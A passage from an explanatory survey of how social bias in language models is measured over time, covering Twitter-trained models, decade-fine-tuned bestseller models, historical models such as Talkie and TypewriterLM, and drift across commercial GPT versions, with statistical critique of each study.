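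The two measures capture different things, so a close match would have been surprising. CrowS-Pairs depends on the difference between groups, which stays the same if tweets about Black and white people become more negative by the same amount. As with newspaper articles, a tweet's tone can also come from its topic, so condolences are likely to count as negative. Several of the female names, such as *Grace*, *Violet* and *Willow*, are also ordinary words.

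### How much could the scores have changed?

Continued training carries old associations forward, as chronological training does with word embeddings. A simple way to picture this is to suppose that each update moves the bias score a fraction *f* of the way towards the score that the new tweets alone would produce:

$$s_t=(1-f)\,s_{t-1}+f\,x_t$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the model's score after update *t*, and *x<sub>t</sub>* is the score from the new tweets alone. Suppose that a model starts at 60 and that tweets suddenly change so that they would produce a score of 50. After ten updates, the model's score would be 50.3 if *f* is 0.3 but 56.0 if *f* is 0.05, so in the second case a researcher would see less than half of the change.

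Nobody has measured *f* for bias. The quick appearance and disappearance of *mask* suggests that *f* can be large when millions of people tweet about the same thing. Stereotypes, such as those about people in trailer parks, come up much less often, and each update in 2020 and 2021 added only 3.5% to 4.7% to the tweets already used. Loureiro and colleagues also found that updates did little to worsen their models' predictions of older tweets. The model from the end of 2021 predicted tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the model made for that quarter did.

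Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, give another reason to expect small effects. They fine-tuned TimeLMs and similar models on older labelled tweets and tested them on newer ones. The models lost accuracy on tasks such as recognising names, even when their earlier training had included tweets from the test period.

Each successive TimeLM has had more training than the last, as well as newer data. When Loureiro and colleagues doubled the number of training tweets from a single quarter, the model got better at predicting tweets from every quarter they tested. A researcher could isolate the effect of the date by training separate copies of the same starting model on equal amounts of text from each quarter, repeating the training several times to measure the noise.

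#### The same test on 190 years of text

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on COHABERT, a series of RoBERTa models further trained on COHA texts from 1810 to 2000. Scores for individual categories varied more across these models than across the Twitter models. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 12.74 for sexual orientation and 3.59 for the overall score.

On StereoSet, however, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.11 over 190 years, compared with 1.09 over two and a half years of tweets. Attitudes and language changed greatly between 1810 and 2000, so the score's small variation can't show that bias was stable. The score may have varied so little because every COHABERT model starts from RoBERTa, which was trained on modern text. Another possible reason is that the models' average score was 49.9, about what random choices would give.

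#### Old questions and two meanings of race

Both benchmarks date from 2020, so they leave out stereotypes that appeared or spread later, including any that came with the pandemic. Researchers still use these items, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes StereoSet as one of the "classic" datasets.

The results for race also differ between the two benchmarks. On CrowS-Pairs, the models preferred the less stereotyped sentence in most race pairs, and scores for race varied more over time than those for any other category. On StereoSet, the models more often preferred the stereotype, and scores for race varied least. Zhou and colleagues point out that CrowS-Pairs concentrates on skin colour. Blodgett and colleagues found that StereoSet mixes up race with nationality, and some of its "race" items are about the weather in Eritrea or whether Morocco is dangerous at night.

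### Later models

The tweets Zhou and colleagues studied stop at the end of 2022 because Twitter interrupted researchers' access in 2023. Ushio and Camacho-Collados used TimeLMs with training data up to December 2022, including a larger version with 354 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about three times as many as RoBERTa-base. Even the larger version is tiny by current standards, and developers of commercial models change their training methods as well as their data. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) uses a series of newer models, each fine-tuned on books from a different decade.

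## Language models built from the text of one period

The Twitter models and COHABERT all began as RoBERTa, so some of their bias came from modern text, whatever researchers added later. Researchers can build a model that reflects a past period more closely than a modern chatbot asked to answer as if it were 1930. They can fine-tune a modern model, which means training it further on text from the period, or train a historical language model from scratch, using only text written before a chosen year.

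Fine-tuning takes little compute and works with a few dozen books, but much of what the model learned earlier remains. Training a model from scratch avoids that problem but takes billions of words, and that much old text is hard to find, transcribe and date.

### Seven decades of bestsellers

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 per decade. They fine-tuned seven copies of each of three modern models (Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B), one copy per decade, by having them complete passages from that decade's novels.

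They then gave every copy 21 unfinished sentences that name a role without saying who fills it, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Each copy completed each sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers by the person's gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. Many answers fitted no category, such as one that said a shooting suspect was a Martian. GPT-4 classified 46 of 50 test answers correctly.

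The main results all come from Llama. The chief executive was a woman in 8% of answers from the 1950s copy and 22% from the 2010s copy. The share rose from 4% to 12% between the 1980s and the 1990s. A newly engaged woman was marrying another woman in 0% of answers for the 1980s and 10% for the 2000s. The person accused of defacing a monument was Muslim in 26% of answers for the 1990s and 38% for the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues link these changes to third-wave feminism, the growing visibility of gay people, and attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

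#### What 50 answers can show

The standard error of a percentage based on *n* independent answers is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 22% of chief executives who are women, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78/50) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the copy's true rate could be between roughly 10% and 34%.

In a comparison of two decades, both estimates have sampling error. The table gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a difference at least as large as Llama's if the two copies had the same true rate. It also gives the results for the other two models.

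| Answer | Decades | Llama | *p* for Llama | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a woman | 1950s to 2010s | 8% to 22% | 0.09 | 20% to 22% | 14% to 30% |
| Chief executive is a woman | 1980s to 1990s | 4% to 12% | 0.27 | 28% to 30% | 32% to 28% |
| Woman is engaged to a woman | 1980s to 2000s | 0% to 10% | 0.06 | 6% to 4% | 4% to 24% |
| Person who defaced the monument is Muslim | 1990s to 2000s | 26% to 38% | 0.28 | 20% to 24% | 44% to 36% |

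None of the four differences is significant at the usual 0.05 level. They were also selected from many comparisons. The study tracked 68 combinations of sentence and category, which gives 408 comparisons between neighbouring decades for each model, so chance alone would produce some sharp jumps. These calculations account only for randomness in the answers, not for the further variation that would come from repeating the fine-tuning or using a different set of bestsellers.

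The trends in the paper's tables are not consistent across all three models, although the paper describes them that way. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, the share of brilliant mathematicians who were Black fell from 28% to 6% in Llama but rose from 20% to 34% in Gemini.

Two trends are more convincing because they appear in every model. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, the share of chief executives who were men fell from 60% to 42% in Llama and Gemini, and from 70% to 46% in Mixtral. The combined drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). Same-sex engagements became more common for both men and women in all three models, and rose from 5% to 18% of all answers about engagements.

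The result for Islam is harder to interpret. Averaged over the three models, the share of Muslims among those who defaced the monument rose from 27% to 41% between the 1950s and the 2010s, but their share among volunteers who hand out food to the needy rose about as much, from 27% to 43%. The later copies mentioned Islam more often in both good and bad roles, so the monument answers alone aren't evidence of growing hostility.

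A sentence about credit card fraud gives better evidence of a negative association. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, the share of fraudsters who were Muslim rose from 42% to 72% in Llama and from 38% to 54% in Mixtral. But Llama's share had risen from 0% in the 1950s to 38% in the 1980s, long before 2001, and Gemini's share never exceeded 4%.

### Did the novels cause the differences?

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the novels and not from the models' earlier training. Their design supports this for differences between decades, because the seven copies of a model share the same earlier training and can differ only because of the novels or noise. But the earlier training could still account for the level of bias in any one decade.

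To check that the models had learned from the novels, the researchers compared the names of people, places and organizations in the models' answers with those in the 1950s novels. Depending on the model, between 0.4% and 1.5% of the names matched before fine-tuning, and 17% to 23% matched afterwards. The models had clearly learned something, but half of the ten test sentences came from the 1950s novels, and the researchers didn't check how many names matched the novels of another decade. A model that had only learned to write like a novelist might also produce many matching names.

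They also fine-tuned Gemini separately on novels that are in Books3 and novels that aren't. Books3 is a collection of about 200,000 books that some developers have used for training. The names matched about equally often (21% and 22%), so it made little difference whether Gemini was likely to have seen the novels before. This test covered names and not bias.

Their main argument is that the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 69% to 73% of answers, and the chief executive was a man in 47% to 53%. However, modern web text probably also links nurses with women, so models with similar earlier training could agree on this without training on the novels.

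Disagreements between the models are more informative. The suspect in a mass shooting was white in 36% of Gemini's answers, 15% of Llama's and 9% of Mixtral's. The person who committed the credit card fraud was Muslim in about a third of Llama's and Mixtral's answers but only 2% of Gemini's. All three models were trained on the same novels, so differences this large must come from the models or the way they were tuned.

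Some answers also show traces of modern text. A Gemini copy tuned on 1980s novels described clothes with a "sassy 90s vibe". In the 1950s copy of Llama, a male coworker's "partner" was another man in 64% of answers, while a man who had just got engaged was marrying another man in only 2%. Using *partner* to mean a same-sex partner is more typical of the present than of 1950s bestsellers.

The term *CEO* doesn't occur in the study's 1950s novels, so Madhusudan and colleagues couldn't compute a word-embedding score for it. They consider it an advantage that a fine-tuned model can still give an answer. But if the model fine-tuned on the 1950s novels associates anything with *CEO*, those associations must come partly from its earlier training.

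A control like the shuffled text of Dubossarsky and colleagues would help. The researchers could fine-tune seven more copies of each model on random mixtures of novels from all the decades. If those copies differed from one another as much as the decade copies do, the apparent trends would be noise.

### Models trained only on old text

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM from scratch on English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, Talkie, on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works published by then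 are in the public domain in the United States.

| | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Events before the cutoff that the model could say something correct about | 20% | 53% |
| Events after the cutoff | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The last two rows give the results for each project's best question-answering version in a test by Luo and colleagues with 1,744 historical events. A model got credit only if it added something correct to the description in the question.

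A model's cutoff is only the latest date in its training text. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out that Talkie, whose cutoff is 1930, is not a model of that year. TypewriterLM has a 1913 cutoff, but most of its text dates from the nineteenth century, so any bias in it mixes attitudes from several generations. Comparing the two models would therefore not show how attitudes changed between 1913 and 1930.

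#### Leakage of later text

Historical models are useful only if their training data contains no later text, which is hard to ensure. A modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old book, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library's records dated every volume by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because a congressional journal that started in 1789 was misdated in the same way.

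Talkie has similar problems. Levine and colleagues removed documents whose wording looked too modern, but the model still has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The low percentages in the table understate the leakage, because the models fail to recall most or many of the events that their training text should cover. If TypewriterLM could recall leaked events as easily as earlier ones, its training text would cover about 0.6/20, or 3%, of later events. The same calculation gives 1.7% for Talkie. These figures are probably still too low, because a leaked event is likely to appear in fewer documents than an event from before the cutoff.

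Researchers also test a cutoff by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of events from different years. The measure is bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}$$

For the basic version of TypewriterLM, the average rises from 1.24 for events before 1914 to 1.60 for later ones, so the typical probability the model gives each letter drops from 0.42 to 0.33. A modern model's average showed no such rise over the same years.

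This test can support a cutoff but can't prove that no later text leaked into the training data. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, found this with a model of Classical Chinese meant to stop at 1840. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After careful redating, Liu still found at least four books written after 1840 and an old medical text with 2,741 notes by its editor from 1924. The surprise test revealed none of this. Surprise rose gradually from the 1820s because the court records in the training text end in 1820, so the test measured which sources the model had covered more than it measured a single cutoff year.

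For research on bias, the most worrying leaks are the hardest to notice. A modern footnote that describes women or colonized peoples in modern terms is harder to spot than a wrong date. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values may have leaked into their model, and that finding them would require prompting it for particular answers and judging each one.

#### Scanning errors

All the text used to train these models comes from paper, and software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read and human-typed versions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on the machine-read text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human-typed text, or about 70% after simple automatic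 cleaning. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts into text that should come from only one period.

Scanning errors can also affect which texts a model learns from. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with scanning-quality scores above 92. This filter makes the text cleaner but may favour well-printed books over cheap ones, and the two may describe poor people or immigrants differently. Nobody has reported how much this matters.

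#### Teaching a historical model to answer questions

A newly trained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers usually fine-tune it on examples written by present-day people or other AI systems, which would introduce modern attitudes into a model built from period text.

Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie further on conversations with Claude. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers admit that using Claude shapes Talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930. An earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this training, as modern chatbots do.

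Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing answers in their training examples to contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus common function words such as *the* and *this*. But a modern model wrote the questions for their smaller set of 1,000 examples and helped choose which examples to keep, so some modern influence is possible here too. A researcher who wants to measure bias would do better to start with the untuned version of the model and look at the probabilities it assigns to words.

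### How well the models match their period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write and judge text like someone from a particular time and place. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, newspapers, novels and schoolbooks. Each question specifies a context, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. The researchers scored models in two ways and got opposite results.

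One method gives a model an authentic answer alongside wrong or anachronistic ones and checks which it rates as most probable. Talkie did best on this test. On questions about missing phrases and sentences, its untuned version chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model with the same design and amount of training but built from modern web text.

In the other method, the model writes its own answer. On the hardest writing tasks, Talkie scored 32.9, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 71. Authentic answers averaged 90 on the same scale. Talkie's answers sounded about 13 years too late on average, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra. Training on old text alone evidently doesn't enable a model to distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s.

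Underwood and colleagues found that commercial models tend to exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms, for example by making female characters too pious. A researcher who used the models' answers to measure changing stereotypes would overestimate the change, so high scores for free writing don't make these models good evidence about past attitudes.

Fine-tuning a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on text from the period raised its score on the missing phrases and sentences from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost level with Talkie's. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model the style of a period well. The test can't show whether it also replaces modern associations, but the answers of the bestseller models suggest that it often doesn't.

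For studies of bias, the probability scores matter more, because methods such as CrowS-Pairs depend on them. Underwood and colleagues describe how researchers could, for example, take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how probable it is in different decades, countries and types of writing. They conclude that no model they tested is accurate enough yet to be a firm basis for this.

### Historical models as simulated respondents

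Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using models trained on historical text as simulated participants in psychological studies. They hoped that such models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the text. Researchers can give a historical model any questionnaire, as often as they like. They can't put new questions to a book from 1850, and people who remember the 1950s have been influenced by everything since.

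The main objection is that most people in the past never published anything. Underwood and colleagues point out that published writing mostly reflects the experience of an elite. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) add that archives kept some writings and lost others, and that digitization narrowed the selection again.

Asking the model more often doesn't correct for differences between published writers and everyone else. In an invented example, one person in ten writes for publication, and 60% of these writers approve of women working for pay, compared with 30% of everyone else. The figure for the whole population is therefore 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30 = 33%. A perfect model of the published text would give 60%, and asking it 10,000 times would only make that wrong figure more precise.

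The problem also affects trends, because who writes changes over time. In the bestseller study, male authors outnumbered female ones, but the gap narrowed in recent decades. The fall in male chief executives could come partly from the growing share of novels by women, even if neither men nor women changed how they wrote. Researchers could reweight text from known authors, much as they do with Project Implicit's data, but weighting cannot recover the views of groups that left almost no writing.

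A model may still be useful as a summary of what people published, which is also all that the studies of word embeddings in old books can measure.

#### Talkie's moral judgements

Yakura and colleagues had 240 British and American participants talk with either Talkie or a modern model, GPT-5.5, and predict the model's moral judgements. Beforehand, participants in both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. The average gap between their ratings of the past and the present fell from 0.80 points on a seven-point scale to about zero among those who talked with Talkie, but hardly changed in the other group. This shows that a historical model can change people's picture of the past, but not that the new picture is accurate.

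To prepare the experiment, the researchers had both models complete 12 sentences based on old survey questions, 25 times each. This comes closer to measuring attitudes directly. The two models gave mostly opposing answers on 10 of the 12 topics, including married women's paid work, same-sex relations and interracial marriage. For interracial marriage, the researchers selected an answer from Talkie that described it as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

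The contrast doesn't measure how much attitudes changed, since the researchers chose contested topics, including some they picked because opinion had moved a great deal. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers had to force it to choose. Its answers reflect its developer's training as well as the text it learned from.

They also compared Talkie with the oldest available polls on eight of the topics, and it agreed with the majority on five. Coin tosses would match the majority on at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that Talkie represents public opinion. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because Gallup began polling in 1935 and asked some of these questions only in the 1950s and 1960s, and opinion may have changed by then.

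A more direct test of bias would use sentence pairs, as CrowS-Pairs does, and compare the probability Talkie assigns to the same ending in each. Running the same test on the modern twin that talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* provides for such comparisons would hold the model's design constant. But the twin was trained on web pages and Talkie on books, newspapers and patents, so a difference in their results could come from the type of text as well as its date.

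Measuring stability would require several models that differ only in period. Ranke-4B, a family of historical models that Luo and colleagues mention, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If each later version is also trained on the text of the earlier ones, most of its bias will carry over from them, as it did in the Twitter models. Training on each period separately would avoid this but would leave less text for each model. Fittschen and colleagues (2026), whose work Liu cites, trained small models from scratch on five periods of English, and a test of bias could use similar models.

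## Successive versions of commercial language models

The people who train historical models choose the training text, so they have some idea why two models differ. Companies that sell chatbots change several things at once between versions, so a new version can give more or less biased answers even if public attitudes have stayed the same. Outsiders learn little about these changes.

Newer versions of OpenAI's GPT models lean less to the left politically than older ones. On race and gender, recent models give few biased answers when asked directly about a group, but indirect tests still show a good deal of bias. One such test showed no clear improvement between two versions, even though the newer version's direct answers were much less biased.

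### Why a new version gives different answers

The most obvious cause of changes between versions is new training text. Another is training on human preferences, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those the raters prefer. The result depends on who the raters are and what instructions they follow, so new raters could change a model's political answers without any new text.

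A model's size may also affect its political leaning. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and found that language models' answers favoured left-leaning parties, especially in larger models. A company that replaces a large model with a smaller, cheaper one might therefore unintentionally shift its chatbot's answers to the right.

New refusal rules can change a model's bias score even if every remaining answer stays the same. In an invented example, a model makes 100 choices, and 60 of them fit the stereotype. The next version refuses the 20 most offensive questions, 18 of which had drawn a stereotyped choice, and answers the other 80 as before. A researcher who leaves out refusals now counts 42 stereotyped choices out of 80, or 52.5%. If 50% counts as unbiased, the apparent bias has fallen by three quarters, from 10 percentage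 points to 2.5. The model has changed for users who ask the offensive questions, but other users get the same answers as before.

Companies also update models without telling users. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, notes that updates are frequent and companies rarely document them in detail. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question in March and June may get answers from two different models with the same name.

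### A framework for measuring drift

Most studies of bias test one version of a model once. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, propose a framework for following bias across versions. It has five parts:

1. Request each model by a dated identifier, so that the same name always refers to the same version.
2. Give the model questionnaires of position statements, with several prompts.
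3. Estimate each version's bias and the drift between versions, with statistical tests of both.
4. Correlate the results of different questionnaires, for example on politics and personality, to find out which biases go together.
5. Ask the model to answer in a role, such as that of a conservative, and check how much the answers depend on the exact instructions.

Bias and drift need different comparisons. If *m<sub>v</sub>* is the average score of version *v*, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the score of a neutral respondent, then

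$$\text{bias}_v=m_v-m_0,\qquad \text{drift}=\text{bias}_2-\text{bias}_1=m_2-m_1$$

Drift is the difference between two versions' scores, so the neutral score cancels out. Researchers can therefore agree on how much a model's score changed even if they disagree about whether it is biased. This is useful because nobody agrees on how a neutral respondent would answer, and a questionnaire's zero point reflects the country and decade in which it was written.

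Aksoy and colleagues applied the framework to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 4,000 generated answers. They found clear political shifts between versions. The newer models leaned less to the left, but they still showed biases and answered personality questions as progressive people typically do.

#### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Four of the same researchers had earlier compared the first two of these models in detail in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024). They gave each model the Political Compass Test 100 times. The test has 62 statements and no neutral answer, and it produces an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social scale.

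| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the version | 1 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Economic score, mean | −6.59 | −5.40 |
| Economic score, standard deviation between runs | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Social score, mean | −6.07 | −4.74 |
| Social score, standard deviation between runs | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The dates are two weeks apart, so the difference must come from how OpenAI built the two models rather than from a change in public attitudes.

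To test for drift, Weber and colleagues used the Brunner-Munzel test, which estimates how often a random run of one model scores higher than a random run of the other:

$$\hat p=P(X<Y)+\tfrac12P(X=Y)$$

Here *X* is a score from GPT-3.5 and *Y* is a score from GPT-4. With no drift, the result would be 0.5. It was 0.91 for the economic score and 0.95 for the social one, and both differences were highly significant. But a researcher who ran each model only once would have had about a 9% chance of finding GPT-4 more left-wing than GPT-3.5 on the economic score.

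Weber and colleagues nevertheless call the reduction in bias negligible. The scores moved by only 6% or 7% of the full scale, and both models stayed well inside the same quarter of the chart. With 100 runs, a statistical test can detect a much smaller change than most users would notice.

Some or even all of this drift may come from GPT-4 answering more mildly. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3% of the time, yet both agreed with 37% of the statements overall. These shares come from 500 runs of each model, which apparently include runs with an assigned role. Suppose an ordinary answer moves the score by one point and a strong answer by two. The average answer would then count 1.31 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.03 for GPT-4, which is 21% less. GPT-4's actual scores were 18% and 22% closer to zero than GPT-3.5's. The test's real scoring may differ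 from this, but GPT-4 could have taken the same side as GPT-3.5 on most statements and just picked the milder option.

The assigned roles changed the scores far more than the update did. When told to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, GPT-3.5 still scored as libertarian on the social scale (−2.95), while GPT-4 scored as authoritarian (2.21). That gap is almost four times as wide as the gap without a role, and it mainly reflects how well each model follows instructions. If a researcher's prompt unintentionally suggests a political viewpoint, a version that follows instructions better may therefore look more biased.

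The order of the tests within a conversation also mattered. When a personality test came before the political one, GPT-3.5's scores for openness and agreeableness correlated with its political scores. The correlations were weaker and not significant when the political test came first.

The exact wording of prompts may matter less for some measures. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions on motions in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments with how the parties had voted. The models showed centre-left and progressive tendencies, which stayed stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Researchers have not yet used the benchmark to track models over time.

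### Direct and indirect tests

In a direct test, researchers name a group and ask about it, as in the Princeton surveys. In an indirect test, they give a model a task that seems to be about something else and infer the bias from its choices, an approach similar to the IAT's. The two kinds of test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 established tests. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), includes questions that can't be answered from the information provided, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. GPT-4 got 98% of these questions right, and it treated groups much the same in two other tests.

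They then tried two indirect tests on GPT-4 and seven other models. In the word association test, the model sorts a list of words between two options, such as *boy* and *girl*. The score is

$$\text{score}=p_A+p_B-1$$

where *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the shares of words in each category that the model pairs with the stereotyped option. Sorting at random gives an average of 0, and the maximum is 1. In one run with 14 school subjects, GPT-4 gave five of the seven sciences to *boy* and five of the seven humanities to *girl*, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it paired all eight pleasant words with *white* and all eight unpleasant words with *black*, for a score of 1.

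Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The word-association test offers no "neither" option, so a model may use a stereotype as the only available clue. The second test makes this explanation less convincing. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a couple called Julia and Ben, then had to decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give management to Ben, although it overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. Biases in these decisions were weaker than in the word associations, but also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

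The models refused 20% of the decision questions and none of the word lists. A stricter refusal rule would therefore affect scores on the decision test first.

#### Stereotypes about a dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for racial bias without mentioning race. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and matching versions in standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am". Each model then completed a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like.

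The score for an adjective *x* compares its probability after the two versions, averaged over *n* pairs of tweets:

$$q(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{African American English version of tweet } i)}{P(x\mid \text{standard version of tweet } i)}$$

A positive score means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely. Because the tweets in each pair have the same meaning, their topic can't explain the difference. The researchers also used unmatched tweets, which are closer to real life, and got similar results.

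The adjectives came from the Princeton surveys, so Hofmann and colleagues could compare the models with students from different decades. The models' stereotypes of the dialect's speakers matched the 1933 results best, and the match weakened with each later survey. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. When the researchers instead asked about African Americans by name, the models' answers were closest to the latest survey, and in most of the models they were more favourable than the students' answers in any of the surveys.

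The 1933 survey, the earliest, contains the most unfavourable traits, so any very negative set of adjectives from the same list will tend to match it best. The models' match with that survey therefore doesn't mean that they learned their stereotypes from text of the 1930s.

The most useful result on stability is a comparison of GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5. Of the two, OpenAI trained only GPT-3.5 with human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of each model's stereotypes on a scale from −2 to 2.

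| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers improved by 0.83 points, while the indirect ones improved by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Because each average comes from only nine prompts, the published figures leave a wide range for the indirect change, from a decline of about 0.3 to an improvement of about 0.55. The indirect answers could have improved, but probably less than the direct ones. The two models may also have differed in more than human feedback.

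Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. A company that tested only direct answers might conclude that its new model was no longer biased.

#### The effect of reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word association test to four kinds of models with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

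| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The score was 69% lower with reasoning on. If a company made reasoning the default, a researcher comparing the chatbot before and after the change could report that most of its bias had disappeared, even though the underlying model was the same.

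Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as *restore* and *cause*. Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress word associations in general. It may weaken associations mainly where developers have trained a model to avoid stereotypes, which would also explain why the model families differ so much.

Low scores on this test also need careful interpretation. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports average scores of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.45 for GPT-4o in medical settings, but only 0.22 for a very small version of Qwen3. The small model may have weaker stereotypes, or it may sort the words more haphazardly, which also brings the score closer to zero.

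### Stories from 23 models

The broadest evidence on models of 2026 comes from fiction. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose one characteristic of the main character, such as a low income, and one situation, such as a job interview. There are 79 characteristics and 36 situations, which makes 2,844 prompts in each of 10 languages.
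2. Have each model write one story of about 200 words for each prompt.
3. Have three models, two of which also wrote stories for the study, read each story and record the main character's age, religion, job and so on, and keep what most of them agree on.
4. Look for characteristics that occur together at least twice as often as expected.
5. Ask people whether each such association reinforces a harmful stereotype.

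The measure in the fourth step is the lift:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

For example, if 3% of all main characters are Jewish but 9% of those who work in finance are, the lift is 3.

In the fifth step, 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the associations from 1 to 5, and each association received about eight ratings. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts, and 12 linked business, finance and law with being Jewish. About a fifth of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

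More capable models, as rated on a public leaderboard, tended to produce slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. The six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, produced between 22 and 33 such associations each. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so we can't tell how much of that difference would remain if the researchers repeated the test.

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, the models linked Latin American immigrants with little education. A company could reduce bias in English and leave it unchanged in Hindi, and testing only in English would not reveal the difference.

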